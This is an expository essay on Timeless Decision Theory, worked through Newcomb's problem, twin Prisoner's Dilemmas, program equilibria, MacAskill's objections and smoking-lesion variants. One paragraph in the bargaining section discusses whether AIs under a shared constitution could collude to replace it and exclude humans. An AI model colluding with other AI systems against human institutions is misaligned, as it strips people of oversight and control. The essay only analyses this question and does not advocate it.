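A causal agent in Andy's position might make the same choice for a different reason. If he distrusts the recording, he may suspect that he is the simulation, in which case his choice would cause the experimenters to fill the box. This reasoning works only if he cares about money that goes to somebody else, and it fails if the Predictor can make its prediction without running a mind that could have such suspicions. Under TDT, he would make the same choice even if he trusted the recording and cared only about his own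 money.

A Predictor might be able to predict Andy's choice without a full simulation, skipping most of his thinking. Yudkowsky compares this to the story of the schoolboy Gauss, who saw at once that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5050 and so skipped the long addition his teacher had intended. Suppose the real Andy sits in a room with green walls. The Predictor runs a million simulations of him in rooms of other colours and finds that 999 in every 1,000 take only box B. As long as Andy doesn't know that green marks the real room, the Predictor can be 99.9% confident that he will also take only box B.

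Defining a computation as having all its inputs fixed causes some trouble here, because deliberating in a blue room and deliberating in a green room are then strictly two computations. One node can stand for the outputs of both Andy's reasoning and the Predictor's shortcut if the Predictor can prove that the two always give the same answer. If the shortcut is merely reliable, the outputs need separate nodes with some connection between them.

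Yudkowsky's solution is to draw an arrow from D to the prediction and attach a probability to it. Let q be the probability that the prediction matches Andy's output, whichever output that is. Then:

Take only box B: q × $1,000,000

Take both boxes: (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000 = (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

For a Predictor that is right 999 times in 1,000, these come to $999,000 and $2,000. One box is better whenever

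q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which simplifies to 2q − 1 > 0.001, or q > 0.5005. The Predictor needs to be right only slightly more than half the time.

| Accuracy of the Predictor | Take only box B | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 99.9% | $999,000 | $2,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

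EDT gives the same figures, as it must when D has no parents and Andy hasn't observed anything downstream. The threshold is low because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. In general, it is one half plus the small prize divided by twice the large one, so if box B could hold only $2,000, the Predictor would have to be right 75% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks it conceivable that a human could reach the accuracy in the 90% row by talking to somebody for an hour and then predicting their answer to Newcomb's problem. He would be sceptical of such a report, but open to persuasion.

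The arithmetic is better justified than the direction of the arrow. Yudkowsky points the arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction because altering the computation, say by changing a parameter, would make the Predictor change its simulation to match, while altering the simulation would not change Andy. This is true, but changing a parameter produces a different computation, whereas the surgery supposes a different output from the same one. Yudkowsky calls his reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". He thinks causal graphs are a poor tool for representing uncertainty about related pieces of mathematics. In a causal chain from A through B and C to D, a person who knows only A can still learn more about D by observing C, whereas in a chain of proofs, knowing A already settles D. If the arrow ever leads the theory to give a high probability to something the agent can see is improbable, he writes,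 someone will have to "junk that solution" and look for a better one.

### A Predictor that may be running something else

Andy may instead be unsure which program the Predictor runs. Yudkowsky represents this uncertainty with a gating variable, which selects the computation that a physical system carries out from several possibilities. Once its value is known, the system's behaviour depends only on the output of the selected computation. He introduces gating variables for a medical case in which a gene determines how a person makes decisions, then suggests using one for the Predictor too. The gating variable has an arrow to the prediction but none to D, because Andy's computation has the same output whether or not the Predictor runs it.

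Suppose the Predictor runs Andy's computation with probability g. Otherwise it fills box B with some probability f that has nothing to do with Andy's choice. The expected payoffs are:

Take only box B: g × $1,000,000 + (1 − g) × f × $1,000,000

Take both boxes: (1 − g) × f × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The term with f is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Taking one box is better by g × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is positive whenever g is greater than 0.001. Yudkowsky writes that Andy will still take one box if there is a "significant probability" that the Predictor's computation correlates with his, and with these payoffs any probability above 0.001 is enough.

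The 0.1% threshold applies to g, and 50.05% is the equivalent threshold for the Predictor's overall accuracy. Accuracy is higher than g because a Predictor that isn't running Andy's computation can still be right by luck. If it flips a coin in those cases, its overall accuracy is g + (1 − g)/2, which is 0.5005 when g is 0.001. Under the same assumption, a Predictor that is right 999 times in 1,000 has a g of 0.998, and the payoffs are again $999,000 and $2,000.

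If the coin is biased, a Predictor's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether Andy should take one box. A Predictor that fills box B every time, in a population where nine players in ten take only that box, is right 90% of the time. This is far above the threshold, but g is zero, so Andy would do better to take both boxes. Yudkowsky rules out this case in a footnote by stipulating that the Predictor's record shows it can tell the two kinds of player apart. Taking only box B is better if the probability that it is full is more than 0.001 higher when Andy outputs "one box" than when he outputs "both boxes". This difference equals g when there is a gating variable and 2q − 1 when there is an arrow with accuracy q, so the two thresholds express the same condition.

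### The missing algorithm, and Altair's version

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky said his theory could be formally specified, but the 2010 paper doesn't formally specify it. After stating the core of the procedure, Yudkowsky postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add "some significant extra steps" related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. He says the best way to justify these steps is to work through a problem that shows why an agent needs them. The paper then turns to free will and determinism and ends without presenting the problem, the steps or the algorithm.

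An option is ratifiable if it has the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. *Back to ratificationism?*, a blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, gives the example of a player who can open either a white box or a black one. She thinks the white box is equally likely to hold a million dollars or one dollar, so its expected payoff is $500,000.50, far more than the black box could contain. But if she chooses white, she learns that a predictor has almost certainly foreseen her choice and put one dollar in the white box and a thousand in the black one. On that supposition she would prefer black, so white isn't ratifiable.

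Yudkowsky can't have had the basic version of Newcomb's problem in mind. Taking one box isn't ratifiable for a causal agent, because if she supposes that she will do it, she expects box B to be full and sees that taking both would pay $1,000 more. But if Andy supposes that he outputs "one box" and then considers revising the output, the revision also changes the simulated choice, so he is still comparing $1,000,000 with $1,000. The extra steps could matter only where supposing an output gives the agent information about a part of the world that isn't downstream of D.

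Alex Altair, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote an account of TDT that came out in April 2013. MIRI (2013) described it as more succinct and precise than Yudkowsky's paper. It recommended Altair's paper as an introduction, but advised anyone who wanted to develop the theory to read Yudkowsky's, which covers more ground.

Altair's *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* gives EDT, CDT and TDT the same formula:

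argmax over a of Σ U(o | a) P(o | a)

The theories differ in whether and how they change the graph before computing probabilities. EDT leaves the graph as it is. CDT cuts the arrows into the physical act. TDT adds logical nodes, treats the node for the agent's own computation as the decision, and cuts any arrows into that node. Altair can write all three using ordinary conditional probabilities because conditioning on a decision node gives the same result as setting it once the cut has removed the node's parents. He describes the logical nodes as an addendum to CDT and compares them with a proposal by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who added nodes for an agent's intentions to Pearl's graphs.

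Altair also describes how TDT would handle a very large graph. It would find every node that is the result of a calculation and group the nodes that share a calculation. Each group would get a logical node with an arrow to every member. One of these logical nodes would represent TDT's own decision in the situation, and TDT would then use its formula to make that decision.

This is more explicit than anything in Yudkowsky's paper, but the difficult part is recognising that two physical processes perform the same calculation. Altair concedes that deciding where to put logical nodes, and with what conditional probabilities, is "not yet an algorithmic process". *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* had already acknowledged that the theory has no complete method for producing the graph when computations depend on one another, are uncertainly correlated, or reason about others without simulating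 them. Yudkowsky defends the theory there by arguing that writers on CDT had taken their counterfactual probabilities for granted, and that in philosophers' puzzles the story supplies the causal structure anyway.

Altair's version has no ratifiability steps either. He mentions one setting, a game between programs that can read each other's source code, in which a complete formal theory would have to be an actual program. In 2013, it was still an open question whether TDT had a formal version for such games.

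## The twin dilemma and how alike two agents must be

Andy's simulated copy existed only to show the experimenters what he would do. Suppose instead that the copy is a second player with winnings of its own. The two play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other has done. They play once, and each cares only about their own payoff:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
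|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. If q is the probability that the copy cooperates, then under CDT cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1, so defecting is better by 1 + q. Two CDT agents therefore get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* lists Allan Gibbard and William Harper, David Lewis, and James Joyce among the many theorists who consider it rational to defect even against a perfect copy. For the opposing view, it cites a 1972 paper by Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit. Proponents of this view argue that identical agents must act alike, so the only real comparison is between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

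The timeless decision diagram for this game has one logical node, D, for the output of the computation that both players run. Arrows go from D to each player's act, and from the two acts to each player's payoff. Setting D to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate and get 3 each, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect and get 1 each, so the computation returns "cooperate". The payoffs of 5 and 0 don't affect the result, because no value of D leads to them.

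Yudkowsky's 2010 paper lists no section on this game in its table of contents, but Altair works through it in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*. Yudkowsky presents the result as a formal version of Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality, in which players who know they reason alike expect to reach the same answer, so they choose the one that is best if everybody chooses it.

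When Yudkowsky described this result in July 2009, a reader objected that if players may reason from symmetry, nobody needs a new theory to solve the dilemma. But a causal agent can accept the symmetry and still defect. She may be certain that her copy will do whatever she does, but when she evaluates cooperating, she changes only her own act. For her reasoning to favor cooperation, she has to intervene on a node for the computation she and her copy share. Adding that node to her graph isn't enough if she still intervenes on her act, because, as *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out, doing so cuts the arrow from the node to the act. Choosing a policy instead of a single act doesn't help either, because in a physical causal model the copy's policy isn't downstream of hers, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes.

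An evidential agent also cooperates, because its own cooperation is evidence that its copy cooperates too. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that cooperating with a twin is not new in itself. The twin dilemma favors TDT over CDT but not over EDT.

### A player who may be different

Real opponents are rarely exact copies. Altair thinks people struggle to agree about the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma largely because the story tells them almost nothing about the other player. In his version of the graph, the node for TDT's output has an arrow to the opponent's act as well as the agent's own, because the opponent might be using TDT. The other algorithms the opponent might be using are also parents of the opponent's act, and Altair merges them into a single node labelled "Not TDT".

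Suppose that the other player runs the agent's computation with probability g, as determined by a gating variable. Otherwise, the other player cooperates with probability p, whatever the agent does. The expected payoffs are:

Cooperate: 3g + (1 − g) × 3p

Defect: g + (1 − g) × (1 + 4p)

Subtracting one from the other shows that cooperating is better when

2g > (1 − g)(1 + p)

The left side is the gain from cooperating if the players share a computation, 3 instead of 1, weighted by the probability that they do. The right side is the cost of cooperating if they don't, which is 1 against a defector and 2 against a cooperator. Solving for g gives g > (1 + p)/(3 + p):

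| Chance that a dissimilar player cooperates | Cooperate if g is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 42.9% |
| 100% | 50% |

The threshold rises with p because a player who cooperates regardless is worth exploiting. It also depends on the payoffs, which Altair labels u₁ to u₄ from worst to best, suggesting the indices as example utilities. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is one half for every p, since defecting against a dissimilar player always gains exactly 1.

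These thresholds are hundreds of times higher than the 0.1% in Newcomb's problem only because the payoffs are closer together. In Yudkowsky and Soares's twin dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays $1,000. If defecting against a dissimilar player earns the agent just $1,000 more than cooperating, the threshold for g is again 0.1%.

An opponent can fall anywhere between a copy of the agent and someone whose act has nothing to do with the agent's. Let a be the probability that the opponent cooperates if the agent's computation outputs "cooperate", and b the probability that the opponent cooperates if it outputs "defect". With the payoffs in the first table, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3a and defecting has an expected payoff of 1 + 4b.

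| Opponent | a | b | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Matches the agent 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Matches the agent 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives the 90% case and calls cooperation prudent in it. Altair suggests that a player who cooperates can often reasonably expect the opponent to cooperate with a probability above one half. With these payoffs, that isn't enough. If the opponent is equally likely to match either choice, cooperating is better only when the probability of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%. Altair's own condition for cooperating, that a should be close to 1 and b close to 0, is safer.

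A high rate of matching is not enough to make cooperating the better choice if it has nothing to do with what the agent chooses, as with a Predictor who fills box B every time. Two strangers who each independently cooperate 95% of the time will make the same choice in about 90% of games, but a and b are both 0.95, so defecting is worth 4.8 and cooperating only 2.85.

A TDT agent therefore cooperates only with partners who reason in much the same way it does. Altair's timeless agent defects against a partner who always cooperates, and a functional agent likewise stops cooperating when it meets a causal agent, according to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*.

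### What counts as the same computation

Two devices can share a computation without having a common origin or similar hardware. Altair imagines Mayan engineers who build a multiplying device from cords and pegs, while cartographers in Song Dynasty China automate the abacus. Both groups enter 758439 and 990452. Their civilisations have presumably exchanged no information for thousands of years, and the machines have no parts in common. If both multiply correctly, one logical node still covers both products, as it did for the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune.

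Minds are harder to compare, because no two players receive exactly the same inputs. Yudkowsky's argument about the colour of Andy's room also applies to twins. If one copy sits in a green room and the other in a blue one, their outputs can still share a node, as long as the colour doesn't affect their reasoning. If one player is tempted to treat herself as a special case because of the colour, her copy will be too, and if both give in they get 1 each.

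Games between computer programs show how much the definition of sameness matters. Altair describes a line of research, begun by Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, in which each program reads the other's source code before choosing. One such program cooperates if and only if the other's code is identical to its own. Nobody can exploit this program, but renaming a variable in one of two copies would turn their mutual cooperation into mutual defection.

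Vladimir Slepnev's 2010 program instead cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Two such programs will cooperate even if their code differs, as long as they have enough time to search for proofs. Each program's cooperation depends on a proof that the other cooperates, and a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that such proofs exist despite the apparent circularity. By the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate too, so S is true. The system can prove this implication, so it can also prove S. Programs with a limited search need a bounded version of the theorem. Altair doesn't count Slepnev's program as a true version of TDT, because it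 also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, and so gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting.

### MacAskill's calculators

Programs have a definite text to compare, but brains and most other physical systems do not. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He is criticizing TDT's successor, but the objection applies equally to TDT because both theories intervene on the output of a computation.

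MacAskill also imagines two calculators. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign land, is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. If the sign means the same in both places, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then outputs its negative, so the algorithms differ. If the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, the algorithms are the same and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary. Even a Predictor who simulates the player would then be running the player's algorithm under one reading of the symbols and a different algorithm under another, so the advice to take one box would depend on the reading.

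A commenter on MacAskill's post replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed translation turns one's outputs into the other's. Similarly, a player can consider what follows if she outputs "two-box" while her simulation outputs the French equivalent. She can ignore other differences between them, such as weight, power consumption and speed, because they don't affect what is in the boxes.

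This seems a good answer to the example. A graph of the two calculators can have one node for the answer, with an arrow to each screen, and a table for the foreign screen that reverses the sign. It predicts the same displays whether we call the reversal notation or arithmetic. The twin dilemma leaves even less room for interpretation, because the payoffs depend on what the players physically do. If somebody crossed the copy's wires so that it defected whenever the original cooperated, the graph would have to include that reversal, whatever we called the copy's algorithm.

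MacAskill's second argument is harder to answer. Most accounts of physical computation say that a process runs an algorithm if some mapping matches its physical states to the algorithm's states. Such mappings are easy to find, so many processes run many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's decision algorithm, then an agent that supposed a different output would also have to suppose a different economy, as well as a different prediction. It would then weigh consequences that have nothing to do with its choice.

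Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher who had commented on MacAskill's draft, agreed that a satisfactory account should not have this consequence and called the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He offered two partial defences in the discussion under MacAskill's post. Bayesians already accept that the probabilities describing a problem are subjective, so perhaps the dependence between computations can be subjective too, although he conceded that more indeterminacy is still worse. He also thinks other subjects need facts about which computation is running. For example, he believes whether an organism is suffering depends on its computations, not on the material that carries them out.

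Neither defence gives a player a way to choose which graph to draw. If the dependence is subjective, two reasonable players could assign very different values of g to the same opponent, and TDT would recommend cooperation to one and defection to the other. If other subjects need facts about computation, that is a reason to look for such facts, but it doesn't show that they exist. A June 2026 blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, still makes this complaint about the later theory, calling it too underspecified to give any real recommendations.

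An agent might learn from experience which other agents resemble it. Demski suggests that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself could find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to discover that the two run on separate computers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related idea, in which artificial agents consider hypotheses that others share some of their subroutines or have independently arrived at similar solutions to similar tasks. The paper uses the twin dilemma to illustrate why this matters. But *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* concludes that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find out what follows from intervening on a logical variable.

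### Bargaining and voting

In his July 2009 post subtitled "Problems I Can't Solve", Yudkowsky acknowledges that TDT handles other agents only when their decisions are functions of a single argument, the TDT agent's own choice. Newcomb's problem specifies this function, and in the twin dilemma it follows from symmetry. The post also lists a coin-toss puzzle related to one of Drescher's, and two problems about groups that show what happens when symmetry is missing.

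The bargaining problem begins as an attempt to describe an opponent who can predict the agent. The agent does better by defecting against an opponent who cooperates unconditionally, so it wants to cooperate only if the opponent will cooperate if and only if the agent does. But the opponent wants the same assurance, so its decision depends on how the agent's decision depends on its own, and so on without end. Two players in the same position can stop the regress by expecting to reach the same conclusion, but players with different options and payoffs can't rely on this, because there may be no choice that counts as "the same" for both. Yudkowsky asked for a general way to resolve the regress but didn't have one himself.

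One reader replied that he could already handle the regress with programs that refer to their own code. He thought the real difficulty in the asymmetric case was that the players must first agree on a fair division of the gains. If they all accepted one way of dividing them, the same method would work there too.

The voting problem came from the economist Robin Hanson. Ten selfish agents, A to J, have to divide a pie by majority vote. Suppose that A to F agree to take a sixth each. A and B can then offer an eighth each to G to J, who were left out, and keep a quarter each for themselves. All six gain, so this division wins. But C to F now have nothing, so G and H can join them and propose a sixth each, and again all six gain. For any division, including an equal split among all ten, some majority can propose another that gives each of its members more.

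Symmetry gives little guidance here. If all ten agents ran one computation on identical inputs, they would make identical proposals. But to form a coalition they have to tell one another apart, so even a difference as trivial as a name can decide who gets pie. By contrast, the twins' graph could leave out the colour of the walls because neither twin had any use for it.

Hanson concluded that if humans and AIs lived under a shared constitution, the AIs could not conspire to replace it and exclude the humans, because any new agreement among them would be open to the same kind of rival offers. Yudkowsky did not intend to rely on this. He wanted a formal theory of what such agents would do, partly to prove that they would discard the constitution. One reader pointed out that the academic field of social choice theory already studied such problems.

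## Correlations that do not come from a shared computation

A TDT agent takes account of a Predictor's forecast or a twin's act because both depend on the output of its own decision computation. Many other things correlate with what an agent does. In a 1969 paper, Nozick compared Newcomb's problem with two examples in which a choice is evidence of a condition it can't affect. Following the dominance principle seems clearly right in those examples, and he asked one-boxers what made Newcomb's problem different. Most two-boxers say nothing does, and Gibbard and Harper wrote that the problems have the same structure. Under TDT, the problems differ because they have different graphs.

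### Gum and throat abscesses

Problems of this kind are named after Gibbard and Harper's story about King Solomon, who wonders whether to send for another man's wife. Rulers who do so often face revolts, but only because a lack of charisma causes both. In a common modern version, a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky replaces smoking with chewing gum, because smoking really does cause cancer and readers find it hard to ignore that.

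In his version, a gene called CGTA makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Gum kills the bacteria that form the abscesses, so it protects everybody who chews it:

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Suppose that half the population has the gene, and that 90% of carriers and 10% of everyone else chew gum. Then 90% of chewers are carriers, compared with 10% of people who don't chew. An evidential agent who doesn't know whether it has the gene calculates its risk of death as follows:

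Chew: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%

Don't chew: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

It therefore avoids gum, although gum would help it with or without the gene. A causal agent cuts the arrow from the gene to the act, so its probability of being a carrier stays at one half:

Chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%

Don't chew: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

The causal agent chews. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* objects that CDT gets the right act from a wrong probability, because it gives chewers a 48.5% chance of dying when 80.9% of chewers in this population die. The mistake does no harm here because it doesn't change which act comes out ahead, but in Newcomb's problem the same mistake costs the agent a million dollars.

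The evidential agent could discover for itself that its estimates are wrong. Yudkowsky imagines that abscesses are only uncomfortable and that each day carries a new chance of getting one. If an evidential agent without the gene chewed gum for a few months, it would get abscesses at the low rate of non-carriers who chew, not the high rate it had predicted.

### A gene that selects the computation

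It isn't obvious how such statistics could arise among people who understand them. Once the table came out, every causal decision theorist would chew gum, with or without the gene, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. Yudkowsky therefore imagines a world in which most people are evidential decision theorists by instinct and avoid gum. Carriers have a mutation that makes them decide differently, and they chew.

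Yudkowsky's timeless decision diagram has two logical nodes. E is the output of the computation that non-carriers run ("avoid gum"), and X is the output of the computation that carriers run ("chew gum"). Both have arrows to a person's act. The gene has an arrow to abscesses and another to the act, where it is a gating variable that selects between E and X. The graph also needs an arrow from chewing to abscesses, because Yudkowsky's table shows gum lowering the death rate among both carriers and non-carriers. He writes, however, that chewing and abscesses are independent once we know whether somebody has the gene.

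The gene has no arrow to E or X. It determines which computation a person's brain carries out, but it can't change either computation's output, just as choosing which sum to enter into a calculator doesn't change the answer to any sum.

Louie, a member of this population, wants to know whether to chew. Suppose he runs X but has no way of telling this, and puts the probability that he is a carrier at one half. If he sets X to "chew", carriers chew and non-carriers still follow E:

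X = chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 11% = 50%

X = avoid: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

If he knows that he runs X, he also knows that he is a carrier, so he compares 89% with 99%. He chews in both cases.

Louie can believe that if he turns out to chew gum, he probably has the gene, and also that his chance of having it would be the same if X had the other output. These beliefs are consistent because the first is an inference from an observation and the second is about an intervention. An evidential agent in his place would wish it had avoided gum, because then it would probably not have the gene. Yudkowsky objects that such an agent is imagining X giving one output in its own case and another in every other carrier. If X's output were "avoid", no carrier would chew, and avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene.

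This problem does contain a shared computation, and Louie takes it into account. Setting X changes what all the carriers do, but not who the carriers are.

### The tickle defence

An evidential agent can also choose to chew if it knows itself well enough. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1984 that the gene has to influence the choice through something, such as a craving for gum. An agent that notices the craving already knows it carries the gene and would learn nothing more about that from chewing, so it compares 89% with 99%. An agent with no craving compares 8% with 11%, and both agents chew. This argument is called the tickle defence, and the craving is the tickle.

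Eells proposed a "meta-tickle" defence for agents that can't identify their own motives. The agent makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence, reconsiders, and repeats this until the decision is stable. Yudkowsky objects that the process may never end. It also led Eells to conclude that an evidential agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent that is already nearly sure of its own choice is also nearly sure what the Predictor foresaw. The act itself then gives no further evidence about box B, so the agent takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky wanted a defence under which the agent chews gum but takes only one box, with a reason for treating the two cases differently.

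In TDT, the agent conditions on the initial state of its computation. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* compares this step to Eells's tickle. An agent whose utility function has a positive term for smoking can infer that it has the gene. But the agent doesn't learn its output by knowing its initial state, so the Predictor's simulation remains correlated with the agent's choice.

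A craving is an input to the decision, while a tentative decision is an estimate of its output. Conditioning on the inputs screens off the gene but not the Predictor, and conditioning on the output as well screens off both. An evidential agent that knew all its inputs and treated its output as unknown would therefore chew gum and take one box, without surgery. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski similarly suggests thinking of surgery in CDT as cutting the links that an agent would screen off if it could condition on every input to its decision.

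Some agents can't see all of their inputs. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* says that an agent that can't observe its own utility function falls outside the theory as formulated.

### Newcomb's Soda

Yudkowsky's paper contains such a case. In a double-blind trial, a pseudo-random algorithm gives half the subjects Chocolate Soda and half Vanilla Soda. Each soda produces a strong but entirely subconscious desire for ice cream of the same flavour, which subjects can detect only by seeing which ice cream they pick. Everyone who drank Chocolate Soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who ate chocolate ice cream had drunk Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk Vanilla Soda.

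Under EDT, chocolate is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Under CDT, the chance of having drunk Chocolate Soda is one half whichever ice cream the agent chooses, so chocolate is worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000. A TDT agent whose decision settles which ice cream it eats gets the same figures as CDT, because the soda isn't downstream of its decision computation.

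The stakes match those in a Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate Predictor. Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. Three chose one box and vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate. The fourth chose both boxes and vanilla. Four people can't establish much, but the three one-boxers' answers are hard to reconcile with Nozick's 1993 suggestion that people give some weight to evidential and some to causal expected utility. Any mixture that gives evidential expected utility enough weight to favour one box should favour chocolate too.

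Yudkowsky also uses the soda problem to argue that EDT is inconsistent over time. Before drinking, an evidential agent would rather commit to vanilla, since a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda it will get. After drinking, it prefers chocolate. Yet the payoff from eating vanilla is the same whether the agent committed to it earlier or chose it at the last minute. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent is the one that wants to commit in advance to something it would otherwise not do.

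The forum essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* argues for eating chocolate. It raises the correlation to 99.9999% and calculates that, over a million games, always eating chocolate would win about $1 trillion in total, while always eating vanilla would win about $1 billion. It argues that there is no reason to treat this case differently from Newcomb's problem, and proposes adding evidential reasoning to TDT.

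These totals assume that the correlation would hold for somebody who always ate the same flavour. But the algorithm assigns the sodas at random, so a person who ate chocolate in all million games would still get Chocolate Soda in only about half of them. She would average $500,000 a game, while somebody who always ate vanilla would average $501,000. The essay replies that the right choice depends on how much the earlier subjects knew. If they knew nothing about the link between soda and ice cream, it accepts that an informed subject should eat vanilla. If they knew as much as the new subject and the correlation appeared anyway, it recommends chocolate. Likewise, if all the earlier subjects had committed in advance and 90% of their choices still matched their sodas, it recommends committing to chocolate. With random assignment, though, such a match could only be luck and would give no reason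 to expect another.

A commenter on the essay argued that the other subjects can't have reasoned carefully about the problem, because if they had, their choices would have been independent of their sodas and no correlation would have appeared. Yudkowsky and Soares object similarly to the smoking version of Solomon's problem, which they call "badly confused". They argue that if everyone were an evidential agent, nobody would smoke, so the statistics must come from people who decide differently, and the agent must be unaware of this. They advise philosophers to abandon the problem. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares defend TDT's successor against a related problem called Murder Lesion, in which a brain lesion tends to cause both attempted murder and bad aim. They argue that the theory gives the right verdict once the case is specified correctly.

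### Where the soda enters the decision

A full description of Newcomb's Soda includes how the subconscious desire affects the choice. The desire could be an input to the agent's computation, determine which computation the agent runs, or interfere with the act after the computation has finished.

In the first case, the soda's influence is an input to the agent's computation. If the agent can read this input after all, it knows which soda it drank, and choosing vanilla gains it $1,000 either way. If it can't, the graph might have a single node for the agent's output, with an arrow from the soda. TDT's verdict then depends entirely on whether it sets that node by surgery, which cuts the arrow, or conditions on it. Surgery favours vanilla by $1,000, while conditioning gives EDT's figures, which favour chocolate by $799,000.

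Demski uses robots to show why an agent with a hidden input might need surgery. Half of them are smoke-lovers, which gain 10 units of utility from smoking, and the rest lose 1. Every robot loses 100 if destroyed. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether or not they smoke. The part of a robot that calculates the value of its options uses its utility function, but the part that holds its beliefs has no access to that function.

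Evidential smoke-lovers almost never smoke, because smoking would be a sign that the hunter is coming for them. If the other robots smoke only by rare accident, smoke-lovers smoke just 1.5 times as often. At that rate, smoking raises a robot's estimate of its chance of destruction from 50% to 60%, and the expected loss exactly cancels the 10 units it gains from smoking. Causal smoke-lovers smoke, and are no more likely to be destroyed.

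One commenter changed the payoffs so that the surgery does harm. Smoking is now worth 10 to a smoke-lover that is about to be destroyed, −90 to a smoke-lover that isn't, and −100 to any other robot. Not smoking is worth 0. Since the hunter destroys every smoke-lover, smoke-lovers do best to smoke. An evidential smoke-lover smokes because it knows that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke. A causal smoke-lover leaves its chance of destruction at one half, calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and doesn't smoke. Another commenter defended this caution, arguing that the robot has no legitimate way to know that it is a smoke-lover. Demski called the case an excellent example and wanted a theory that used this information without treating the act as a way to control one's own preferences.

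A timeless agent that cut the arrow from a hidden input into a single output node would also calculate −40. But a computation has all its inputs fixed, so robots with different utility functions run different computations, and the graph should have a node for each. Yudkowsky and Soares use this second possibility for the smoking problem. In their graph, the lesion determines which of two utility functions an agent has, and therefore which of two decision functions it runs. The agent can't tell which one it is running. Setting the output of that function doesn't change p, the probability of the lesion. For an agent with the lesion, the expected value of smoking is higher than that of not smoking by p × $1,000, the value of smoking multiplied by the chance that this function controls the act.

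The same graph solves the commenter's version of the robot problem. If the smoke-lovers' computation outputs "smoke", only smoke-lovers smoke. The robot has an even chance of being a smoke-lover, in which case it gets 10. Otherwise it runs the other computation, doesn't smoke, and gets 0. The expected value is 5, compared with 0 for the output "don't smoke", so the robot smokes. In Newcomb's Soda, if half the subjects run one computation, half run another, and none can tell which they are running, setting one's own output to vanilla instead of chocolate gains 0.5 × $1,000 = $500.

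*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* relies on a version of this possibility in its reply to the commenter who thought careful reasoners would break the correlation. Perhaps the sodas affect which decision theory people find convincing, so that most of those who drank Chocolate Soda favour evidential reasoning and eat chocolate. If so, an agent that notices itself reasoning causally has evidence that it didn't drink Chocolate Soda. Eating chocolate wouldn't weaken that evidence, and it would cost $1,000. An agent that had settled on a decision theory before drinking and stuck to it wouldn't get this evidence.

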